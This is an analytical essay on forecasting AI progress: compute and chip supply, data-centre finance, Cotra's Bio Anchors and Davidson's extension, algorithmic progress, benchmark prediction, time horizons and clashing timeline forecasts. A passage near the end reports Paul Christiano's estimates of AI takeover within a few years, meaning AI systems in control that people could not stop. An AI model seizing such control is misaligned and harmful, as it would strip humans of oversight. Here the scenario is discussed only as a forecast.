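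The memory shortage may keep one of AI 2027's forecasts from coming true. Dean expected the power needs of AI data centres to grow by 33 gigawatts in 2027, from 29 to 62. The IEA cites analysts who think memory makers can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. An extra 20% for cooling would bring that to 30 gigawatts, slightly less than Dean forecast. More efficient chips could still deliver the computing power he expected.

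Finance may be the least predictable limit. The IEA's projections imply $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. The biggest cloud companies were set to spend almost all the cash their businesses generated in 2026 on capital expenditure. In October, Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares to finance AI. That month Blodget described rising interest rates and collapsing share prices at CoreWeave and similar companies, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build capacity for AI developers.

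Anthropic can pay its bills for now. The $69.8 billion due over the next year is close to its current annualized revenue of $68 billion, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also warned that some suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver late, or not at all, if that financing became scarce.

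These debts connect companies that look separate in a list of projects. One investment vehicle borrowed about $35 billion and owns Google chips that it leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic's revenue fell so far that it stopped paying its lease, Broadcom and the lenders would lose money, and the lenders might then be less willing to finance the next data centre.

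## Why does knowing the compute not settle the capability?

Forecasters can use leases, permits and chip orders to estimate fairly well how much computing power developers will have in two years. They must still work out what systems trained with that power will be able to do. This requires estimating how fast training methods will improve, how a model's prediction error will translate into test scores, and whether a model with high scores can do a job. The best-known attempt to forecast capability from compute went wrong mainly in its estimate of progress in training methods.

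### Bio Anchors and its successor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Her model, Bio Anchors, treats compute as the main bottleneck, which, as Epoch AI explains, lets a forecaster work with a measurable quantity. The forecaster estimates how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 methods, and then when a developer will have that much.

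Nobody knew how much training a transformative system would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Several start from the human brain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander explains that a human-level system would perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second when running. If each parameter accounts for about ten of those operations, the system would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, almost 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. The training it needs also depends on how far ahead it has to plan, so Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. Another estimate was the total computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted six such estimates and combined them into one probability distribution.

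Cotra then assumed that the requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, as researchers found better methods. She expected spending on the largest affordable training run to be $1 billion in 2025, double about every two years until 2040, and then grow more slowly, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years.

The forecast date is the first year in which the largest affordable run meets the compute requirement, which shrinks as algorithms improve. This is the first year in which C(t) × A(t) ≥ R, where C(t) is the compute of the largest run in year t, A(t) is the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and R is the compute needed with 2020 methods. The product C(t) × A(t) is effective compute. According to Hadshar, the model with Cotra's best guesses gave an 8% chance of meeting the requirement by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78%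 by 2100.

Tom Davidson extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but added feedback, because AI that can do some research should speed up the rest. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

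Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. Modelling investment and its bottlenecks in more detail raised this estimate to about 12 years. When he then assumed that AI would take over a growing share of research on algorithms and chips, and of the wider economy, the estimate fell to about five years. In simulations with randomly varied inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gives for Bio Anchors.

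### An error that compounds

Both dates are still in the future, but both now look late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander traced most of the error to algorithms, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared the models' inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But they assumed that better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.0. According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, and it grew 10.7-fold.

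On those figures, effective compute after five years is about 230 times the forecast ((10.7/3.6)⁵). Algorithms account for a factor of about 65 ((3.0/1.3)⁵).

But the 3.6 looks like a mistake. Earlier in the same post, Alexander uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, and multiplying it by 3.0 for algorithms gives roughly 10.7. The original settings of Davidson's model implied that effective compute would grow only about 2.5-fold a year. That makes the five-year gap about 1,400-fold, the same 65 for algorithms times about 22 for physical compute. So Davidson's model also underestimated an input, physical compute, partly because it didn't account for training runs getting longer.

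Cotra's assumptions implied that the largest training run in 2025 would be close to the size of Grok 4's, so the 22-fold error doesn't apply to her figures for that year. Nearly all of her error up to then came from algorithms.

The date also depends on how much compute the capability requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he put the largest training run so far at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute would close that gap in 29 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or in 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Crox got a similar result when he put Epoch AI's growth rates into the full model, which moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

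Crox also had to lower the compute requirement to reach 2030, the date Alexander quotes. He judged that AI systems from late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which nobody can check by counting chips. This cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000, to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. To measure the shift, a researcher has to find equally capable models built with different methods and know how much compute each one took.

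Cotra had few such comparisons. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had no transformative system to optimise, whereas they can optimise directly for a narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

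| Estimate | Subject | Compute needed halves every | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2–3.5 years | 3- to 6-fold |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Image recognition | 1.6 years | 9-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 16 months | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Image recognition | 9 months | 100-fold |
| Epoch AI's rate in the report card | Language models | 7.6 months | 240-fold |

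Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already found the big savings in compute. He cites later research in which progress rates on easy and hard tasks differed by a factor of ten. This can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's nine-month estimate is also for image recognition.

The superforecasters badly underestimated spending but expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, although their question was narrower. When Hadshar put their median forecasts for algorithms, spending and prices into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The faster progress they expected in algorithms didn't make up for the slow growth they expected in spending and in compute per dollar.

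Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Over two years, threefold annual growth compounds to a 9-fold gain, and MIRI's range compounds to a 256- to 3,600-fold gain.

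Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The usual threefold figure comes from data up to 2023 and covers only pretraining. MIRI includes post-training, and measures how fast compute requirements fall for matching an existing level of capability. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which the developer of the strongest model can't do.

The gain from an invention also depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does better than older designs when the networks are large, but worse when they are small. Researchers who test the same invention on small networks will therefore measure a different gain than researchers who test it on large ones.

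Chips are much easier to count than capability is to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales may be off by a factor of 1.5, but not by a factor of 100.

### How Cotra's critics fared

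The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's Bio Anchors report was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. This objection has hardly mattered so far, because AI improved rapidly without Moore's law limiting it. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image recognition. Most of her error turned out to come from that forecast.

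Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Over ten years, growth of 1.3-fold a year produces a 14-fold gain, while threefold growth produces a 59,000-fold gain. A model that included both growth rates would have given early dates much more weight. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

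Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected researchers to discover techniques that would make the calculation irrelevant. He therefore expected transformative AI earlier than Cotra did. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the timing but wrong about the reason, because the scaling laws have mostly held and no such technique has appeared.

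*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The essay also explains that rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. When someone multiplies five numbers that are each wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, but much less well for a growth rate, because the same error repeats every year.

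A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little choice. The commenter answered that in her 2022 update she shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which simply raised that figure, so she did have a choice. Neither of them could show what had influenced her.

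### From prediction error to test scores

A forecaster who knew a future model's effective compute exactly would still have to predict its test scores from that number. Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, but scores can stay near zero for a long time before they rise, even while loss falls smoothly.

Suppose a test requires N correct tokens in a row, and the model's average loss on those tokens is L. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the chance of a perfect answer is e^(−N·L). For a 20-token answer, a loss of 0.3 per token gives a chance of about 0.2%. Halving the loss once raises the chance to 5%, twice to 22%, and three times to 47%. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, each halving takes about 100 times as much compute.

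On a test of 100 such questions, the weakest model would probably score zero. A forecaster who saw only that score would have no trend to extrapolate, even though the model's loss was already falling steadily. The logarithm of the success rate is easier to extrapolate because in this example it equals −N·L, so it changes as smoothly as the loss.

OpenAI's researchers used this idea to predict GPT-4's programming ability in advance. They sorted problems into groups by how well smaller models had done on them, then fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the success rate. The method worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a test on which scores had fallen as models grew. The test required a model to judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have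 wrongly predicted a lower score.

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of the few wrong answers on offer. A larger model might raise the right answer's probability from 10% to 20% but raise one wrong answer's from 8% to 25%. It would then get the question wrong despite having become better at predicting the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five families of models on 12 tests and found that each step from raw probabilities to accuracy weakened the relationship with compute.

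A model's average score over many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) predicted scores for models with ten times as much compute as the models he based his predictions on. His average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined score over a set of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks.

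Near the middle of the scale, even the larger error of 18 points is about 0.75 log-odds, or only four to five months of progress on a benchmark that improves as fast as Cybench did in 2025. Owen extrapolated over about a year and a half of growth in compute, so individual task scores were roughly as predictable as some spending totals.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores change with scale. It found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. In the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, predictions from release date beat predictions from compute. Using release date avoids some of this difficulty, but only as long as algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before.

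### Reasoning models and agents

That rate changed in 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, that September. These models use extra compute to reason at length before they answer, and a count of training compute doesn't include that extra compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

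The fitted date for the acceleration, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is slightly wrong or something else contributed. Comparing reasoning models with other models may also exaggerate their effect, because developers probably stopped putting their best work into models that don't reason. But the acceleration appears in both measures, and a forecast based only on training compute would have missed it.

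GPT-5 and Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025, show how loosely training compute and capability had become connected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that estimate, Grok 4 used at least two and a half times as much as GPT-5 but was not much better.

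One commenter on that essay defended Cotra by arguing that reasoning gives a limited boost, because working longer makes each answer more expensive until hiring a person is cheaper. The commenter also thought that rewarding models for successful attempts was an extremely inefficient way to train them, and that its early gains looked large because developers had started from almost nothing. If so, reasoning should have raised scores once and left the later trend much as before. Instead, the index has kept rising at the faster rate for two years, so the effect has lasted longer than it should have if the commenter were right.

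Tools can raise a model's score without any new training. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the software faults in SWE-bench. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it was given relevant files and asked for a repair in one attempt. With the same training compute, it fixed 12.5% when it could open and edit files, run the code and try again.

### A high score and a finished job

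Davidson separates what AI can do from what people use it for. In his model, AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every person it replaces. Even then, companies may not have started using it. Davidson acknowledges that his model ignores the delay between developing a system and putting it to use.

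A benchmark usually tests none of these conditions. In August 2025, METR graded Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two ways on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR's researchers reviewed was ready for the project to accept. It often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. Newer models write much better code, but automatic tests still check only part of what a software team needs.

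Reliability also matters more in a job than on a test. A model that succeeds at 90% of tasks has a respectable score, but if a job consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes, the model has only a 35% chance of getting through all ten. At 99% per task, that chance rises to 90%. Usefulness can therefore increase sharply when benchmark scores have almost stopped rising.

Benchmark problems may also differ from the work people want done. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten said that coding assistants are excellent at writing a Game Boy emulator, because thousands of examples are public, but hopeless at untangling a company's decades-old private software. This is one person's experience, and the tools have improved since, but it suggests why a model trained on public code could do better on a public benchmark than on a company's private software.

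### A steadier scale for capability

Some people think these difficulties come more from bad measures than from capability itself. Alexander argues that progress has been smooth on almost any reasonable scale, with only two real changes in trend, one around 2010 in the growth of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons. On this view, a forecaster should ignore single benchmarks and extrapolate the trend in a composite index or in the time horizon.

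The table extends trends that were visible at the time to November 2026 so that they can be tested against recent results. The first row uses the index's growth rate from before 2024, about 7.4 points a year, and the second uses its rate between September 2024 and November 2025, 15 points a year. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and a 40% acceleration shortens that to five.

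| Trend extended to November 2026 | Forecast | Outcome | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index from September 2024, at the older rate | 153 | 174 | About 12 months early |
| Capabilities index from November 2025, at the newer rate | 168 | 174 | 2–4 months early |
| 50% time horizon from March 2025, doubling every seven months | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours | 8 months early |
| 50% time horizon from March 2025, doubling every five months | 16 hours | Up to 27 hours | 3 months early |

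Someone who used the newer trends would have forecast capability about as accurately as AI Futures Project forecast chip production, but someone who used the older ones would have done at least as badly as the stock analysts did on spending. All four forecasts were too low. The outcomes are slightly uncertain because METR's latest figure comes from new, harder tasks, and Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, so older and newer scores may not match exactly.

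So capability is quite predictable on these scales for about a year, provided the trend doesn't bend. But a forecaster still has to decide what level on the scale corresponds to the ability in question. AI Futures Project uses time horizons instead of Cotra's comparisons with the brain to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that a leading company would value above its human programmers. The group has guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. The upper figure is about four times the lower one, so at the pace of the past 20 months, the width of that range alone shifts the forecast date by about eight months.

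## How far should today's forecasts be trusted?

Companies have already ordered much of what they will build in 2027, so a reader can check forecasts of AI investment and compute against contracts. Forecasts of AI capability have no such contracts behind them, so they depend on trends and judgement. As of late 2026, the dates in the leading ones differ by more than twenty years.

### Spending, chips and electricity

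By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given only qualitative guidance on their capital expenditure for 2027, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year, which leaves about $205 to $225 billion for the last quarter. If quarterly spending stayed at that level, the total for 2027 would be $820 to $900 billion, roughly 14% to 22% more than in 2026. If annual spending instead grew by 84%, the year-on-year rate in the third quarter, it would reach about $1.3 trillion.

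Contracts cover part of this. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written item on a Chinese financial news site, puts the commitments of these four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion over the coming years. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, about five times what it expects to spend in 2026. But the total spans several years and includes leases and energy, so it can't be used to calculate capital expenditure for 2027. Deliveries can also be delayed. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, or 3%, because outside suppliers were late with capacity. The commitments make a collapse in spending in 2027 unlikely, but any forecast of growth far above the current rate is still an extrapolation.

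Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. Using that rate as a forecast assumes that the trend will continue. Existing orders, and factories already in operation or under construction, largely determine how many chips companies can buy in 2027. Forecasts of growth after about 2028 are extrapolations that depend on which years the forecaster includes. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips, as Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

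Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures total capacity since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. If capacity doubles every seven months from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it will grow about 116-fold. If it doubles every nine months, it will grow about 40-fold. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

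In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. That requires growth of about 15% a year, slightly less than the 17% growth in 2025. Data centres now under construction account for about the next two years of that growth. The rest depends on projects that developers may never build, on future sales of servers, and on governments keeping to their stated policies.

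This projection is hard to reconcile with computing power doubling every nine months. By the lower estimate, AI data centres could draw about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 160 terawatt-hours a year at full power. If AI took the entire increase of 500 terawatt-hours, its electricity use would grow about fourfold by 2030. Computing power that doubled every nine months would grow about 100-fold in the same five years. For both forecasts to come true, chips would have to do about 24 times as much computing per unit of electricity, almost doubling their efficiency every year. But newer chips use only about 25% less power per H100-equivalent than OpenAI's chips did at the end of 2025. So either growth in computing power will slow or the IEA's figure is too low. Shortages of power and memory make a slowdown plausible, though most forecasters who expected one in recent years were wrong.

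### Dates for very capable AI

METR's latest estimate is that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If that continues, the best public models' 50% time horizon will rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, at the end of 2027.

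The doubling time seems reliable. METR estimates how long each task takes by averaging the times of skilled people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed attempts and tasks few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a shift of that size equals only about four months of progress.

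A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the internal figures lag by 18 or 19 months. Naam also found that the gap was widening. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, since METR did not measure these horizons directly. But even if METR's trend is accurate for test tasks, forecasts based on it could be more than a year too early for practical research.

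The LEAP panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047, as the year when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the AI has to beat them on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

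Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If they do agree, the median date is 2050. The experts' upper quartile was 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the overall even-odds date to about 2057. The panel could also take a while to recognise that an AI meets the definition after a company has built it.

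AI Futures Project's dates are far earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave about a 20% chance that a somewhat weaker kind of AI will arrive by 2039. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved a Millennium problem, but half a year of news can't explain most of that difference.

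AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR would not have been surprised if progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. AI Futures Project derived its speed-up of 1.7 from these figures. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, which would lead to quite different dates.

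Cotra (2026) also relied on the METR report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without seeing the removed parts. She calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her agreement with AI Futures Project is weak confirmation because both started from the same numbers.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his odds as 10% within one year, and near 50% within three if AI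 companies take no proactive steps. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

Forecasters' past results are little help in judging whether a takeover will happen, because nobody has a scored record on such events. They are more relevant to the one-in-three chance, which is a capability forecast due in November 2027.

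### Past errors applied to a current forecast

AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate white-collar work will exist before 2028, which puts the even-odds date at about the end of 2027. The group made this forecast about 14 months before that date. Errors in other people's forecasts over similar periods show how far off it could be.

| Past error | Applied to the end of 2027 |
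|---|---|
| LEAP's experts on LiveCodeBench Pro: about 12 months too slow | End of 2026 |
| AI 2027: progress at 65–75% of the predicted pace | May to August 2028 |
| AI Digest survey on SWE-bench Verified: up to 13 months too fast | January 2029 |
| Company leaders, by Todd's rule: up to three times as long as promised | April 2030 |

Based on the errors on test scores, the interval runs from the end of 2026 to January 2029. Including company leaders' forecasts of practical work extends it to spring 2030. The early end is already implausible, because the group doesn't expect even a superhuman AI researcher before 2027.

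This range is based on some of the worst misses in a small collection, and it has no stated probability, such as 90%. Most of those misses were on tests with a fixed scoring method. A forecast about all white-collar work could miss by much more, because someone first has to judge what level of test performance would be enough. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported a change in such a judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a leading company's programmers, but he lowered this to one year after seeing one impressive model. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, this change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months.

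The same exercise is almost useless for LEAP's forecast of 2050. AI researchers' 30-year forecast for a famous mathematics problem was 28 years too long. A proportionally equal error would bring LEAP's date forward to about 2028. LEAP's date could also be too early, with no clear limit on how much, as the long survival of radiology as a profession shows. The two groups' central dates are far apart, but their past errors are so large that neither group's record rules out the other's date.

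### Should forecasts be moved earlier?

Since most panels and surveys underestimated AI, a reader might move every new capability forecast to an earlier date. LEAP's latest survey supports this. When it opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The panel was too cautious even after seeing AI beat its earlier forecasts.

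But readers don't need to adjust for a mistake that a forecaster has already corrected. Todd at first guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is the best evidence that the bias can disappear, though it is one person's account of less than a year of forecasts.

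People who already expect rapid progress can also overshoot. In the survey about 2025, Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project finished tenth out of 413, but his weakest result relative to other respondents was on SWE-benchVerified, where he expected too much progress. His colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen also expected too much progress on RE-Bench, where they made their worst errors, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasting even faster progress would have made these errors larger.

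AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while the group's August 2026 model underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Adjusting all of the group's forecasts in the same direction would therefore have made at least one of them worse.

Correcting the assumption behind a forecast makes more sense than correcting its date. If a forecast assumes that time horizons double every seven months, a reader can substitute the faster recent rate and recalculate. But moving a forecast earlier when it already assumes doubling every 3.6 months counts the same acceleration twice. By this test, LEAP's forecasts of time horizons probably still need some correction, and the AI Futures Project's dates don't. LEAP's median forecast of 2050 is harder to correct because it doesn't show what rate of progress the experts assumed or what they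 thought would delay AI in jobs.

### Credit from one forecast to another

A forecaster's success in predicting the number of AI chips should usually add very little weight to their forecast of what AI will do with them. Someone can predict chip sales from factory plans and orders without knowing how fast algorithms will improve or how good an AI must be to do a job. A capability forecast also relies on assumptions about these, and if they are wrong, it fails even if the chip forecast was accurate.

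A correct chip forecast can be weak evidence that the same forecaster will be right about capability. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all forecasters are skilled, and that skilled forecasters get 80% of their chip forecasts and 50% of their capability forecasts right, while the others get 40% and 30% right. A forecaster picked at random then has a 40% chance of being right about capability. If that forecaster gets a chip forecast right, the chance that they are skilled rises from 50% to 67%, but their chance of being right about capability rises only to 43%.

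People make the same mistake when they treat accurate forecasts of test scores as evidence for forecasts about jobs. In the survey about 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI later forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, so the results give no reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. AI Futures Project pointed out that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date.

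Defenders of Aschenbrenner or AI Futures Project can reply that both took fast trends seriously when many professionals expected them to fade, and that this habit helps in predicting test scores as well as chips. The 2022 tournament gives this reply some support, because its experts beat the superforecasters on both training cost and benchmarks. So a forecaster who extended the chip trend correctly deserves some extra trust when extending another well-measured trend, such as time horizons. That extra trust shouldn't extend to a claim that a given time horizon is enough to replace researchers, because no trend shows where that threshold is.

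### Forecasts that are easier to check

Forecasters could make their forecasts easier to judge by publishing separate ones for chips, training compute, algorithmic progress, test scores and use at work. For example, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government and a 10% chance of a takeover within a year. If a takeover requires such AI, these figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. A critic can then dispute the speed of progress and the danger of the AI separately.

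Forecasters could also make capability forecasts conditional on compute. For example, someone could forecast the 80% time horizon at the end of 2028 if the largest known training run exceeds 10²⁸ FLOP, and make a second forecast if it doesn't. Scorers would cancel the forecast whose condition wasn't met. If the other forecast was wrong, the forecaster couldn't blame an unexpected shortage of chips.

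AI Futures Project's model already connects capability to effective compute, but the connection is hard to estimate. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would let AI replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This speedup is closer to the milestone they want to predict, but outsiders can't easily measure it.

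Publishing a forecast's full range, including the chance that the event never happens, would also prevent confusion about what a headline date means. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as the date its authors expected. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast allows for long delays.

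### What AI forecasters can add

All this would require far more forecasts than human experts have time to make, but AI could supply them cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster could update its forecasts on hundreds of questions about data-centre permits, chip deliveries and company spending every day.

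About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what compute causes. Companies might start a huge training run because recent models were already improving quickly, and time horizons would then be longer even if the extra compute did little. AI could help by forecasting many combinations of conditions, such as high compute with slow recent progress, that a person would never have time to consider. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study showing how well it works. The institute is testing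 AI on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results.

AI forecasters have so far been no better than people at avoiding the usual error of underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. One miss doesn't prove a bias, but Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. For now, AI forecasters are more useful for tracking construction and spending than for correcting a panel's forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive.
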